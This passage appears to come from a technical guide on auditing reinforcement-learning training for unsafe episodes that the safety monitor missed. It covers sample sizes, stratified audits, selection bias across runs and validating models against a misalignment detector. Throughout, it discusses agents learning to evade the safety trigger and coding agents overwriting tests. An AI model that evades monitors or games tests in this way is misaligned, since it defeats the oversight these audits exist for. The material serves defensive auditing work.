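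Human reviewers make errors too, and these affect the audit's estimates. If reviewers catch 80% of unsafe episodes, the 30 they found in the worked example imply about 37 or 38 in the sample, and about 184 missed events in the batch instead of 147. If they wrongly call 2% of safe episodes unsafe, they will report about 4 events in a sample of 200 that has none. Auditors can measure both kinds of error by mixing in some recordings with known answers. It also helps to hide from reviewers whether the trigger fired, since a flag can influence their judgment.

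### When harm is rare or slow to appear

The cost of an audit depends mainly on how rare missed events are. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a fifth of its value at 95% confidence, a random audit needs roughly

$$96 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

episodes. At 15% this is about 540, and at 4.1%, the proportion of toxic comments among those that the keyword filter left in place, about 2,250. At 1 in 1,000 it is about 96,000. If each review takes five minutes, that comes to 8,000 hours of work. Showing only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is much cheaper, because 3,000 audits with no unsafe events are enough, or about 250 hours.

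Stratified sampling can reduce the labelling needed. The designer uses a classifier to sort the unflagged episodes into groups by how suspicious they look, labels a random sample from each group, and weights each result by the size of its group. In simulations, Wei and colleagues found that the best version cut labelling by up to half. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still supply the labels.

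The estimate must weight each group's audit results by the group's size. Suppose that 100 of 980 unflagged episodes look suspicious. The designer audits 50 of these and finds 20 unsafe, then audits 150 of the other 880 and finds 15 unsafe. The weighted estimate is 40 plus 88, or 128 missed events. Pooling the two samples without weighting would give a rate of 35 in 200, or about 172 missed events. The unsuspicious group accounts for more than two-thirds of the estimated missed events in this example. It should get a reasonable share of the audits, since an agent that has learned to evade detection may also look harmless to the classifier.

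Slow harm needs a different remedy, because more audits don't help if the damage isn't visible yet. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. The same questions apply to a worn gear or a faulty change to a program. If damage takes 10 days to show on average, and the delays are exponentially distributed, an audit after one day will detect less than 10% of the damage.

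The designer can keep a random sample of robots or software environments running and inspect them later for damage. If that takes too long for training, the designer has to use an intermediate measurement, such as the accumulated load on each gear. That measurement is also a proxy, so someone should eventually compare it with the real damage.

### Choosing between runs

A check that is never part of the reward can still lose its independence if the designer uses it to pick the best run, partly because a run can look best by luck. Suppose that 20 runs are equally bad, with 5% of their unflagged episodes unsafe, and that the designer audits 100 of these episodes from each. The expected count is 5 unsafe episodes per run, but there is a 92% chance that at least one run shows 2 or fewer. If the designer releases that run and reports its audit, the reported rate of harm will be less than half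 the true rate. Auditing the chosen run again on new episodes removes this bias.

A fresh audit doesn't fix a blind spot in the check. If some runs have learned behaviour that the check can't detect, they will pass the fresh audit too, and selection will favour them over runs whose harm is detectable. The preference also affects choices other than the seed. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019), on image classifiers, lists tuning a model's structure and training settings as another way for a model to become dependent on its test set.

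People disagree about how serious this is compared with training on the check directly. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 blog post, gives an example in which 90% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce a misaligned model, one with the wrong aims. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer puts the test in the training objective instead, and misaligned models need only a small change to pass, the chance probably stays near the original 10%.

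The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason to use a check to select models rather than train on it. But it treats the attempts as independent. A comment below the post objects that the ideas will probably tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will then end up with a good one only 10% of the time, because when no idea works, a bad model eventually passes by chance. The post also acknowledges that developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which can lead to overfitting to the test. It considers this a much smaller problem in practice than training on the test.

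*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, argues that different measurements suit different purposes, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can measure afterwards. This favours having two checks, one for comparing runs and settings and another kept for the final choice. If the chosen model fails the final check and the designer adjusts the training in response, that check has started to influence selection too. The designer should report how many models failed before one passed, since a pass on the first attempt is much stronger evidence than a pass on the twentieth.

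### After a bad result

The right response depends on which pattern the measurements show. If the monitor is broken, the designer should repair it and run the fixed test set through the training code again. If the agent has withdrawn from the task, the designer should look for false alarms and for ways to make safe success easier or more rewarding.

If the agent is evading the trigger, the designer should first change the measurement so that it tracks the harm more closely, for example by replacing torso force with the load on every part. If that measurement would still miss some unsafe behaviour, a second one with an unrelated basis can cover it. Raising the penalty instead takes only one line of code, but it also makes more thorough evasion more rewarding, as the earlier calculations showed.

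Removing the opportunity for harm is better still where possible, because it works without any detection. A coding agent can't overwrite tests on a machine it has no access to, and a robot whose controller limits arm speed can't swing its wrists hard into the ground. *MiMo-V2.6* describes using audit findings to clean up environments and restrict access. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* turns each of its fixes into a test verified by execution, which makes it harder for the same loophole to return unnoticed.

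After the trigger is repaired, it is usually safer to restart from a checkpoint saved before missed events began to rise, because an agent that has learned to evade the old trigger may need only a small change to evade the new one. If the designer has made the independent check part of the trigger, the next run needs a new independent check.
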